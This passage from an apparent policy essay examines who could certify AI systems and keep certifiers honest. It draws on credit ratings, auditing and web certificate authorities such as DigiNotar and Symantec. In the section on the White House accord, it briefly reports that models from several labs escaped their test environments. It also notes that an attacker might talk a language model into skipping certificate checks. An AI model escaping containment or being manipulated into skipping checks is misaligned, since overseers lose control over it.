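An issuer could certify how the developer works instead of predicting how the model will behave. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that AI companies already have internal safety systems and argues that they now need independent standards and audits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes one such system, which combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers look for bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limitations.

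An auditor can find out from records and interviews whether a company carried out these steps before a release. The answer is close to yes or no, and it doesn't change when someone finds a new attack. One certificate would also cover many products. But a company can follow every step and still release a harmful model, just as a factory with a certified quality system can make a bad product. A small developer with a safe model but few written procedures might fail the audit.

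The other option is to certify only the disclosure: the issuer would confirm that a particular version of a system got a stated result on a given test and date. This comes closest to a web certificate. The statement is either true or false, it remains true after the system changes, and checking it can take little work if the test is automatic. The issuer can certify a poor result as easily as a good one, so it has less reason to argue with the operator about a pass mark.

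The issuer could certify that Shortlister left out 72 of 800 suitable applicants in a test on Irish applications, and that this result is consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 11%. It could not honestly shorten that to "reliable", so the employer has to decide whether missing 9% of suitable applicants is too many and whether Irish applications resemble its own. An operator could also disclose only its best results, unless the scheme required the same standard measures from everyone.

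## Who would issue AI certificates and who would pay them

Even a plain statement, such as that Shortlister left out 72 of 800 suitable applicants, needs a signer who gains nothing by making it sound better. Most proposals call for an "independent" issuer, but that word can mean several things. Four questions make it more precise:

- Who chooses the issuer?
- Who pays it?
- Who can inspect its work?
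- Who can remove it?

A web certificate authority does badly on the first two. The site owner chooses the authority and pays it, unless it is free, as Let's Encrypt is. It does better on the other two, because anyone can search the public logs for wrongly issued certificates, and browser makers can drop an authority from their trust stores. The domain check also leaves little room for leniency. An issuer of AI certificates has to choose test cases, define failure and judge doubtful answers, and it could favour a paying customer at each step without writing anything false.

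### Private regulators that compete

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete on price and method, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

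Private firms can often hire specialists and change their methods faster than a government can. But the design only works if the government can measure results. It can count car crashes, but it would struggle to count the cyberattacks that a model made slightly easier. It also can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which regulator was too lax.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the scheme voluntary and offers developers a reward for joining:

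1. A legislature authorises a commission to approve private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and have shown that they are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may seek certification from one of these bodies, which publishes standards for safety and security and audits the developer once a year.
3. While the certification lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
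4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws it because the developer has broken the standards.
5. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and can revoke its approval of a negligent one, for example one that ignored violations.

Ball calls the commission's approval a licence, but it works more like accreditation. A body without it could still publish opinions about developers, but those opinions would not protect anyone from a lawsuit.

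Ball would certify the company rather than each model, partly because developers update their models almost every week. That makes sense for supervising a large laboratory, but it would not help much if an employer wanted to know how one version of Shortlister treats applicants.

The case for the legal protection rests partly on a comparison with other basic technologies. If a fraudster uses the telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball also points out that only about half of the money awarded in US tort cases reaches the victims. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball adds that the threat of lawsuits may lead a developer that discovers an unlikely but serious danger to keep quiet, so that it can later argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

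Victims would bear the cost of this protection. Suppose a certified developer carelessly leaves a gap in its safeguards and a criminal uses the model to empty someone's bank account. If the carelessness falls short of gross negligence, the victim can sue only the criminal, who may be untraceable. The newsletter version went further and protected certified developers from all tort liability in the state. One reader replied that developers need the threat of liability to make them consider dangers that no standard covers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that outside assessment in general could "do more to protect AI companies than people" if lawmakers design it badly.

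California's SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembles Ball's design, although Ball says he had no part in drafting any legislation. Under the original version of the bill, the state's attorney general would approve private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. A developer with a certificate from one of them would have an affirmative defence against claims for injury or damage to property. A victim could still sue, and the developer would have to raise the certificate in court.

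### One body for the whole industry

US stockbrokers have a private, non-profit regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A firm that deals with the public generally has to join, pay fees and submit to inspections, and FINRA can fine its members or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

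Developers would fund a similar body for AI, but a developer that disliked its findings could not take its fees elsewhere. This would remove the main reason for an issuer to be lenient. The industry would still have some influence. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so few of them can threaten its budget, whereas an AI body might depend on half a dozen large companies for most of its income and much of its expertise. Developers and the public would also have no alternative if the only issuer was slow or used poor tests.

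The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes keeping several auditing firms but no longer letting developers choose among them. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, finance the market through fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would have no commercial reason to please a developer, because the developer could not hire them again.

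In its memo, the Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors under federal oversight to a federal testing agency because of two recent Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* required courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The Federation expects such rulings to erode agencies' ability to provide neutral technical oversight. Its own proposal has the same problem, because the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president who could replace its leaders could influence which auditors it accredited. Because the fees are voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could also stay out, unless customers or the law gave them a reason to join.

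Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a more modest step, a common fund run by an outside organisation. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially managed. The fund would set entry requirements for assessors, including experience of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and good internal security. It would also approve evaluation methods, with advice from industry, academia and non-profits. Assessors would depend less on any one developer, though the fund would still depend on its contributors.

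### What exists in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union already has official issuers. Under the AI Act, a national authority designates testing organisations as notified bodies, which examine high-risk systems and issue certificates. The provider chooses the notified body and pays it. Notified bodies matter mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The Act lets providers of most high-risk systems, including those for lending and hiring, assess themselves, so Shortlister's operator could sign its own declaration. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) overstates the Act's requirements when it reports that AI for uses such as underwriting loans must pass an external assessment before it goes on the market.

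The high-risk duties will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products, so there is little evidence yet of how strict notified bodies will be with AI. As a useful precaution, the Act requires a provider that applies to a notified body to declare that it has not made the same application to another one, and it requires notified bodies to tell each other about the approvals they refuse or withdraw.

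Without these rules, an operator could apply to one issuer after another until one passed a bad system by mistake, much as it could retake a single issuer's test. If every issuer were honest but wrongly passed 10% of bad systems, independently of the others, an operator that applied to five would have a 41% chance of getting a bad system certified.

Illinois has gone further than the EU for the largest developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require these developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, checking safety procedures and compliance with the law. At the federal level, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion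 draft from the US House of Representatives, includes a subtitle on independent verification. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents the draft as part of a convergence on independent verification that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fathom advocates independent verification, and Ball was a fellow there while developing the proposal for private certifiers.

Britain has so far concentrated on building a market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies that provide AI assurance, which means checking and vouching for AI systems. They added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. But third-party firms make up only a small part of that market. These figures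 don't measure quality, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and its work as largely ad hoc.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines certification with insurance. AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination, an established audit of a company's controls for areas such as security. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the combination includes technical tests of the agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly testing is more frequent than Ball's annual audit and better suited to products that change often.

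As Dyson argued, an insurer has its own money at stake. But that incentive applies only to losses that somebody can claim for. If Shortlister wrongly rejects an applicant who never finds out, the insurer pays nothing.

Donors could also pay for outside scrutiny. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to campaign for independent audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, and that customers and insurers could push laboratories towards audits even if governments do not. Donations let an assessor work without fees from developers, but they raise questions about the donors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors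 have financed much AI safety work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

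1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on the findings.

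The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta escaped their test environments. It creates no new legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement.

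On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to "aim to" hold a board committee review by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

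The deadlines require a company to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards against which the auditor would check its controls. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards and best practices, so they will help decide what their auditors look for.

Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, welcomed the accord but objected that it does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by undergoing a thorough examination or merely by obtaining a favourable report on a few selected controls. An assessor might also have helped design the controls it was judging. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work.

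Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and such rules would favour established firms like it. The objection is still good, because it concerns gaps in the accord that anyone can check. The suggested remedy deserves more caution, because strict accreditation could exclude small research groups that are good at finding dangerous behaviour but have never carried out a formal audit. Desai does recognise that technical evaluators and professional auditors have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

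The table applies the four questions to the main designs.

| Design | Who chooses the issuer? | Who pays it? | Who inspects its work? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield | The company, from a list of licensed regulators | The company | The government | The government |
| Ball | The developer, from a list of approved bodies | Presumably the developer | A government commission | The commission |
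| Body modelled on FINRA | Nobody, since there is only one | All members, through fees | A government agency | The government |
| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |
| EU notified bodies | The provider | The provider | A national authority | The national authority |
| White House accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board | The company |

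In several of these designs the company chooses and pays the issuer, but only the accord also leaves it to the company to inspect and remove the issuer. A company could therefore replace even excellent auditors if it disliked their results. The accord's audit findings also go to the company's board, whereas an AI certificate would be for people deciding whether to rely on a model.

### What happened when borrowers paid for credit ratings

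Economists call the conflict of interest in such arrangements the issuer-pays problem. The name comes from the bond market, where the "issuer" is the borrower who sells the bond and pays an agency to rate it. In AI certification, the developer corresponds to the borrower and the certificate issuer to the rating agency.

Rating agencies used to charge investors for their ratings. Moody's started charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from those of Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency would have the most to gain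 from rating generously.

Competition seems to have made matters worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings from Moody's and S&P went up and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Agencies compete to please the borrowers who choose them, and borrowers want high ratings. Clark and Hadfield's design and Ball's both rely on competition to improve quality, so they could have the same problem.

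The best-known failure came in the financial crisis. Of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Fees were one cause, but the rating agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. AI certificate issuers could fail in the same way, because their tests are also uncertain and they could decide doubtful cases in favor of the customers who pay them.

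A similar problem arose in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The United States then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. The accord's board committee resembles that committee, but the accord's terms, as Desai describes them, include nothing like the ban on selling other services.

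### How well the proposed cures would work

Hyperdimensional acknowledges that developers might all choose the laxest certifier. Ball's proposal makes that choice risky, because if the government finds a certifier negligent and revokes its approval, every developer it covers loses its legal protection. Honest developers could move to another certifier, but other certifiers might all refuse a developer that had caused a scandal.

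Whether this would deter developers depends on how likely revocation is. If a lax certifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and a sudden loss of protection would cost the developer $200 million, using that certifier saves money on average unless the chance of revocation is above 5% a year. The government would also find it hardest to act against the certifier with the most clients, because revocation would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

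Auditing has already had this problem. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and postponed the criminal charge. Many observers attributed that decision to fear of losing another firm. Ball's penalty would be more credible if the government could also fine a certifier, or bar it from taking new clients, without cancelling everyone's protection.

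The evidence for assigning auditors neutrally is stronger. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate results. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

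The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse includes the first two of these changes, random or at least neutral assignment and payment from shared fees. The experiment made all the changes together, so it does not show whether those two would be enough without the repeated measurements. A clearinghouse should therefore set aside part of its income to pay a second auditor to repeat a random sample of the work. This would be cheap for Shortlister, since another issuer could run the same 4,000 applications through the system and compare the results.

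Such a repeat assessment is much harder for the largest models. An inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney twice, but two teams of skilled attackers may honestly reach different conclusions about a model's safeguards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If the correct answer is unknown, it is hard to tell a lenient issuer from an unlucky one. A disclosure certificate reduces the difficulty because a second issuer only has to reproduce a stated result, not a general judgement that the model is safe.

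Even if a neutral fund paid issuers, they would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. A developer could punish a critical assessor by refusing to work with it again. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a contributor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unpleasant for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. The same loss would threaten the existence of a firm that only audited frontier models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this problem. Fortune reports that companies whose models could pose systemic risks have to give external evaluators free access for testing. But issuers would be safe from retaliation only if someone other than the developer also decided which evaluators get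 that access.

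## How certificate authorities are kept honest, and who could do the same for AI

Most web certificate authorities charge the sites they check. For years they worked out of public view, and several issued certificates they should have refused. Browser makers took over policing them because they could stop trusting an authority without going through a court or a regulator.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. On 19 July 2011, a month after an intruder had entered its network, a routine check found 128 fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar revoked them and another 204 over the next eight days, but did not promptly tell its customers or the government. It missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com, which somebody used from 4 August to intercept traffic from Iran to Google.

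A user in Iran exposed the fraud in late August by asking on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome could detect the fake certificate because Google had built a list of its own genuine keys into the browser. The security firm Fox-IT then investigated and found 531 fraudulent certificates (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*). DigiNotar's server had received requests to check the fake Google certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. A single weak password had given access to all the servers that signed certificates. Yet an independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

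DigiNotar had no record of some of the fraudulent certificates, so nobody could revoke them all individually. Browser makers removed its roots instead, which meant browsers also rejected its honest customers' certificates, and the company went bankrupt. ENISA saw a weakness beyond DigiNotar, because browsers trusted about 600 authorities and accepted a certificate for any site from any of them, so every site was only as safe as the worst-run authority.

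### Symantec

In September 2015, according to SecurityWeek, Google learned from public logs that Thawte, one of Symantec's certificate brands, had prepared a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec called it an internal test and disclosed 23 such certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reported that Google then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec admitted to 164 more certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

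In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla mailing list reported more bad certificates. As Google investigated, the count grew from 127 to at least 30,000. Google concluded that Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision, and had not disclosed their failings in time. Symantec called the count "exaggerated and misleading", according to The Hacker News (2017), and complained that Google had singled it out. A certificate issued without proper checks can still be accurate, so the 30,000 were not necessarily all false, but browsers could not tell which ones were accurate.

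Symantec was also too big to remove all at once. It had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in early 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42% of the checks that Firefox made. Chrome therefore withdrew trust in stages, finishing in October 2018, 19 months after Google's first proposal. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) records that Symantec chose to sell the business to DigiCert instead of building a new system.

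Some site owners protested that Google was punishing innocent customers. These customers were harmed, but they could get a certificate from another authority. Certified AI companies would have fewer alternatives if a scheme had only two or three issuers, and a new issuer might need weeks to repeat the tests.

### Entrust and eMudhra

Entrust lost browsers' trust without any known break-in. In Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the Chrome team cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome now shows a full-page warning for certificates Entrust issued after 11 November 2024, though it still accepted older ones. Mozilla also withdrew its trust. Entrust's chief executive said the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. That may be true, but when an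 authority repeatedly fails to fix small problems, browser makers have little reason to expect it to handle a serious one well.

Browser makers now act much faster in an emergency. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that anyone could work out eight private keys belonging to the Indian authority eMudhra, because a faulty script had generated them with almost no randomness. With such a key, an attacker could have forged a certificate for any website. Mozilla blocked the eight intermediate certificates in under three hours, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple two days after the report and Microsoft three days after. eMudhra announced its exit from the global web certificate business within five days. However, the keys had been weak since April 2025, and an outsider found the flaw.

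### Root programmes and shared rules

Each large browser or operating system maker runs a root programme, with rules for which certificate authorities its software trusts. Authorities must undergo audits and report their mistakes publicly. For example, Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026) is a file anyone can read, in which outsiders and programme staff question eMudhra about its keys.

Audits alone are a weak safeguard. Ryan Hurst, a security engineer who consulted for DigiNotar in the 1990s, explains on the blog Unmitigated Risk that auditors usually examine a small sample of records supplied by the company paying them. Root programmes can also punish certificate authorities, with penalties of increasing severity. They can demand extra logging, as Google did with Symantec in 2015, reject only new certificates, as with Entrust, or remove a root as a last resort.

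The CA/Browser Forum writes the common rules. Under its bylaws as of 2017, a new rule needed votes from two-thirds of the authorities and more than half of the browser makers, not counting abstentions. Authorities could therefore block a Forum rule, but they could not stop a browser maker from imposing it alone. In 2019 they voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about a year, and Apple imposed that limit in its own software in 2020. When the Forum voted in 2025 on cutting certificate lifetimes to 47 days, 25 authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against, according to its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). All four browser makers that voted also supported it.

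### How a log exposes a bad certificate

Google proposed Certificate Transparency in 2012, after the attack on DigiNotar. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry.
3. The authority includes these timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. Chrome and Safari reject a certificate without them.
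5. Domain owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates they did not request.

The log operator must not be able to delete an entry unnoticed, so the log combines all entries into a single hash. For four certificates with hashes a, b, c and d, it is

top = Hash(Hash(a ‖ b) ‖ Hash(c ‖ d)).

Changing or deleting any certificate changes the top hash, which outsiders can record and compare. The operator can prove that the first certificate is in the log by supplying only b and Hash(c ‖ d). The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, and needs only about 30 hashes for a billion certificates.

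A log does not prevent an authority from signing a bad certificate, but the authority cannot later deny its signature. Logging also protected Chrome's users from the weak eMudhra keys. An attacker could have signed a forged certificate, but Chrome would have rejected it unless it was in a public log. Zeltser reports that no certificate from those eight intermediates was in the logs before the block.

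Somebody still has to read the log entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for its public directory service. Cloudflare runs certificate logs and offers alerts to its customers, yet it missed all twelve. The company admitted, "We failed three times," according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, though Chrome, Firefox and Apple's systems did not. Hurst adds that attackers can also search the logs to find the authorities that make the most mistakes.

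### Why revocation failed and lifetimes shrank

An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, but browsers then have to check whether it has been revoked. In the older method, the browser checked with the authority's server. If it got no response, it usually connected anyway, because otherwise a faulty server would have made legitimate sites unreachable. An attacker who could intercept a user's traffic could therefore also block this check. DigiNotar's server, as was normal at the time, also returned "good" for any certificate missing from its records, including the fake Google certificate.

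Google and Mozilla now send lists of important revocations to their browsers, but a lot of other software never checks whether a certificate has been revoked. Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) warns that a download tool supplied with Apple's macOS could still trust eMudhra's certificates after macOS had blocked them.

Expiry works even in software that ignores revocation, because the expiry date is in the certificate. If a thief steals a site's key at a random moment and nobody revokes the certificate, the thief can use the key for half the certificate's lifetime on average. That was 199 days under the 398-day limit in force until March 2026, and will be about 24 days under the 47-day limit. Let's Encrypt is shortening lifetimes faster than the rules require. Its standard certificate will last 64 days from February 2027 and 45 days from 2028, and site owners can choose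 six-day certificates, according to *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

Short lifetimes also make new rules harder to evade. Some authorities had backdated certificates so that older, looser requirements would apply, as the CA/Browser Forum (2019) acknowledged. With a 47-day limit, a certificate backdated by two months has already expired. But short lifetimes would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who could have issued new certificates.

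### How browsers made certificates almost compulsory

Browser makers put pressure on sites gradually. From January 2017 Chrome labelled a page "Not secure" if it asked for a password or card number without HTTPS, and in July 2018 Google extended the label to all pages without HTTPS. Browsers also stopped giving such pages access to some features, including the visitor's location. They show a full-page warning when a certificate is invalid. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned site owners that keeping an old Symantec certificate would break their sites in major browsers.

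Early browser warnings about certificates were easy to ignore. ENISA cites a New Zealand bank that accidentally let its certificate expire, after which all but one of 300 users dismissed the warning. Browser makers later made warnings harder to dismiss, and an online shop that loses even a tenth of its visitors to a warning has a strong reason to get a certificate. Requiring certificates was also reasonable by then, because Let's Encrypt had been issuing them for free since late 2015.

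A browser is a good enforcer because it checks every connection and can refuse one. Refusing usually does little harm to the browser's maker, since the site can replace its certificate and visitors then return. A browser maker takes a bigger risk when it acts alone because, as Google noted, people tend to blame the browser if only one rejects an authority. Browser makers also have interests of their own. Google runs a certificate authority, and in 2017 many of its own certificates depended on a root that belonged to Symantec.

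### Who could refuse an uncertified AI system

Several kinds of organisation and software could play the browser's part for AI, but none of them fits it as well.

| Candidate | What it could refuse | What refusing would cost | Does it also sell AI? | When it could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems and app stores | To list an app or send data to a model | Popular apps and commission | Apple, Google and Microsoft all offer AI | At each app update, or at each request if the device checks |
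| Cloud providers | To run a model or list it in a catalogue | Rent, some of it from very large customers | Amazon, Google and Microsoft do | Whenever a server loads a model |
| Model hubs | To host or recommend a file | Uploads and visitors | Some do | At each upload or download |
| Other AI agents | To share data, accept work or pay | The user's task may fail | Their makers usually do | At every contact |
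| Public purchasers | To buy a system or renew a contract | A cheaper or better product | Rarely | At purchase, or at each use if the contract allows |
| Insurers | To cover a system, or to do so at the normal price | Premiums | Rarely | Usually once a year |

An app store can remove an app from millions of phones, but its reviewers see only the app and not the model on the developer's server, which the developer can replace without submitting anything new. A check by the phone itself would be closer to what a browser does, and Apple already has one for its own service, Private Cloud Compute. According to Hurst, Apple's servers report which software they are running, and Apple publishes every version for inspection. The user's device checks each server and sends no data to one that fails. Apple could extend the check to certified models from other companies, but it would then be judging its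 competitors. The current check is also limited to how the servers handle data and doesn't measure how well the model performs.

Cloud providers can more easily see which model is running because they control the machines. But Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that refused one of these developers would hurt its investment and lose one of its largest customers. Developers with their own data centres could avoid the check.

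Model hubs could make signatures and certificates a condition of uploading. Maven Central, a hub for Java software, already requires signatures. On Hugging Face, where signing is optional, the rate is under 2%. Hubs have good reasons to be stricter. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* cites researchers who found more than a hundred cases of malware on Hugging Face, and Ullrich, in *Cloudflare Response to 1.1.1.1 Certificate*, mentions that strangers could take over the names of deleted accounts there. Signing takes little effort, but requiring independent tests would drive away many volunteers. Hubs also have no control over models that people can only use through a company's website.

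An AI agent could check a certificate each time it contacts another system, as a browser does with websites. Before sending a job seeker's CV to Shortlister, for example, the agent's software could look for a certificate from an accepted issuer, compare the hashes and confirm that the job is within the certificate's scope. Ordinary code should run these checks, because an attacker might persuade the language model to skip them. Deciding which issuers to accept is harder. If the agent's maker decides, it could favour issuers that are lenient towards its own products. A shared list with public reasons for every removal would limit this. A job seeker whose agent refused to apply might still switch to a less careful one.

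Public purchasers have the fewest conflicts of interest, since they buy AI and seldom sell it. The US government already generally requires cloud services to have a security authorisation, under a programme called FedRAMP, before federal agencies can use them. A hospital or employment office could similarly require a certificate in its contract and have its own software check the running model at every session. Refusing uncertified systems might also leave a hospital without the best one available. A purchaser protects only the people it serves, though a developer that gets a certificate for a government contract can show it to everyone else.

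Insurers can charge more to cover an AI system that lacks a certificate, which is milder than refusing cover. But they normally examine a system only when they write the policy, long before a particular applicant encounters it.

Public purchasers look like the best place to start. They could copy the browsers' gradual approach by first asking bidders to disclose whether they have a certificate, then preferring those that do, and finally requiring one. Requiring one immediately would exclude nearly all bidders, because few would have one yet.

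### A public log of AI certificates

The purchaser's software could also reject any certificate that was not in a public log. An entry for Shortlister might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of the test | Example Test House registers a test of version 2.3 on 12 October 2026, before starting | A failed test that nobody published, or applications to several issuers |
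| Certificate | Certificate 0042, with its hashes, scope and results | A certificate in an operator's name that the operator never requested, or different versions for different readers |
| Log's timestamp | 1 December 2026 | Backdating |
| Evidence | A hash of the confidential test file | Later changes to the evidence |
| Status | Valid, or revoked with a date and reason | A quiet withdrawal after complaints |

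Registering tests in advance follows medicine, where researchers register clinical trials so that disappointing ones are harder to hide. If Shortlister's operator tried five issuers and only the fifth passed the system, readers of the register would see five registrations and one certificate. They could also compare issuers' pass rates. An issuer that passes 98% of applicants while others pass 70% deserves a closer look, though it may have better applicants.

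The log would not show whether a result was true. On the web, a domain owner can recognise a bad certificate at once because it knows which certificates it requested. No outsider has similar knowledge about Shortlister's disparity ratio of 0.88. The operator may know the figure is wrong, but it has no reason to report an error in its favour. Finding a false result would take a second test, and the hash of the evidence would then help show whether the first issuer had changed its file. The log also could not reveal a trial run that the issuer and operator had agreed not to register, or a server running a different model.

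### How long an AI certificate should last

A website can keep the same key for the life of its certificate, but a hosted AI model may change many times in that period. Ball observed that developers update their models almost every week. At that rate, even a 47-day certificate would outlast six versions, and a one-year certificate about fifty. Hurst criticizes annual audits for a similar reason, which is that the system an auditor described is rarely the one running when somebody relies on it.

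An issuer could retest every new version, but only automated tests would keep up with weekly changes. Or the developer could keep a dated version unchanged for customers who need a certified one, as some developers already do for customers who want predictable results. But an unchanged version also misses fixes. If somebody finds a way around its safeguards, customers may have to choose between a certified model and a safer one until the issuer has tested the fix.

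Even if a version doesn't change, its certificate needs a time limit. The web's rules set separate limits for how long a certificate lasts and how long an authority may rely on an earlier check, and an AI scheme could do the same. Shortlister's issuer could rerun its full tests every three months, and after any change to the model or prompt, but issue certificates that last only six days. Before each renewal, the issuer would automatically check that the hashes still matched and that nobody had reported a serious problem. If somebody had, the issuer would stop renewing, and employers' software would reject Shortlister within six days, even if the software never checked for revocations.

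## What people read into a trust mark

Software can check a certificate's scope and date without knowing anything about AI, but a person has to notice the certificate, understand it and act on it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a July 2026 paper from the Digital Trust Council, argues that independent certification would make trustworthiness "measurable, comparable, and commercially rewarded". That reward depends on buyers interpreting the certificate correctly. Browser makers have tested on a very large scale whether people interpret such marks correctly.

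### Whether people notice

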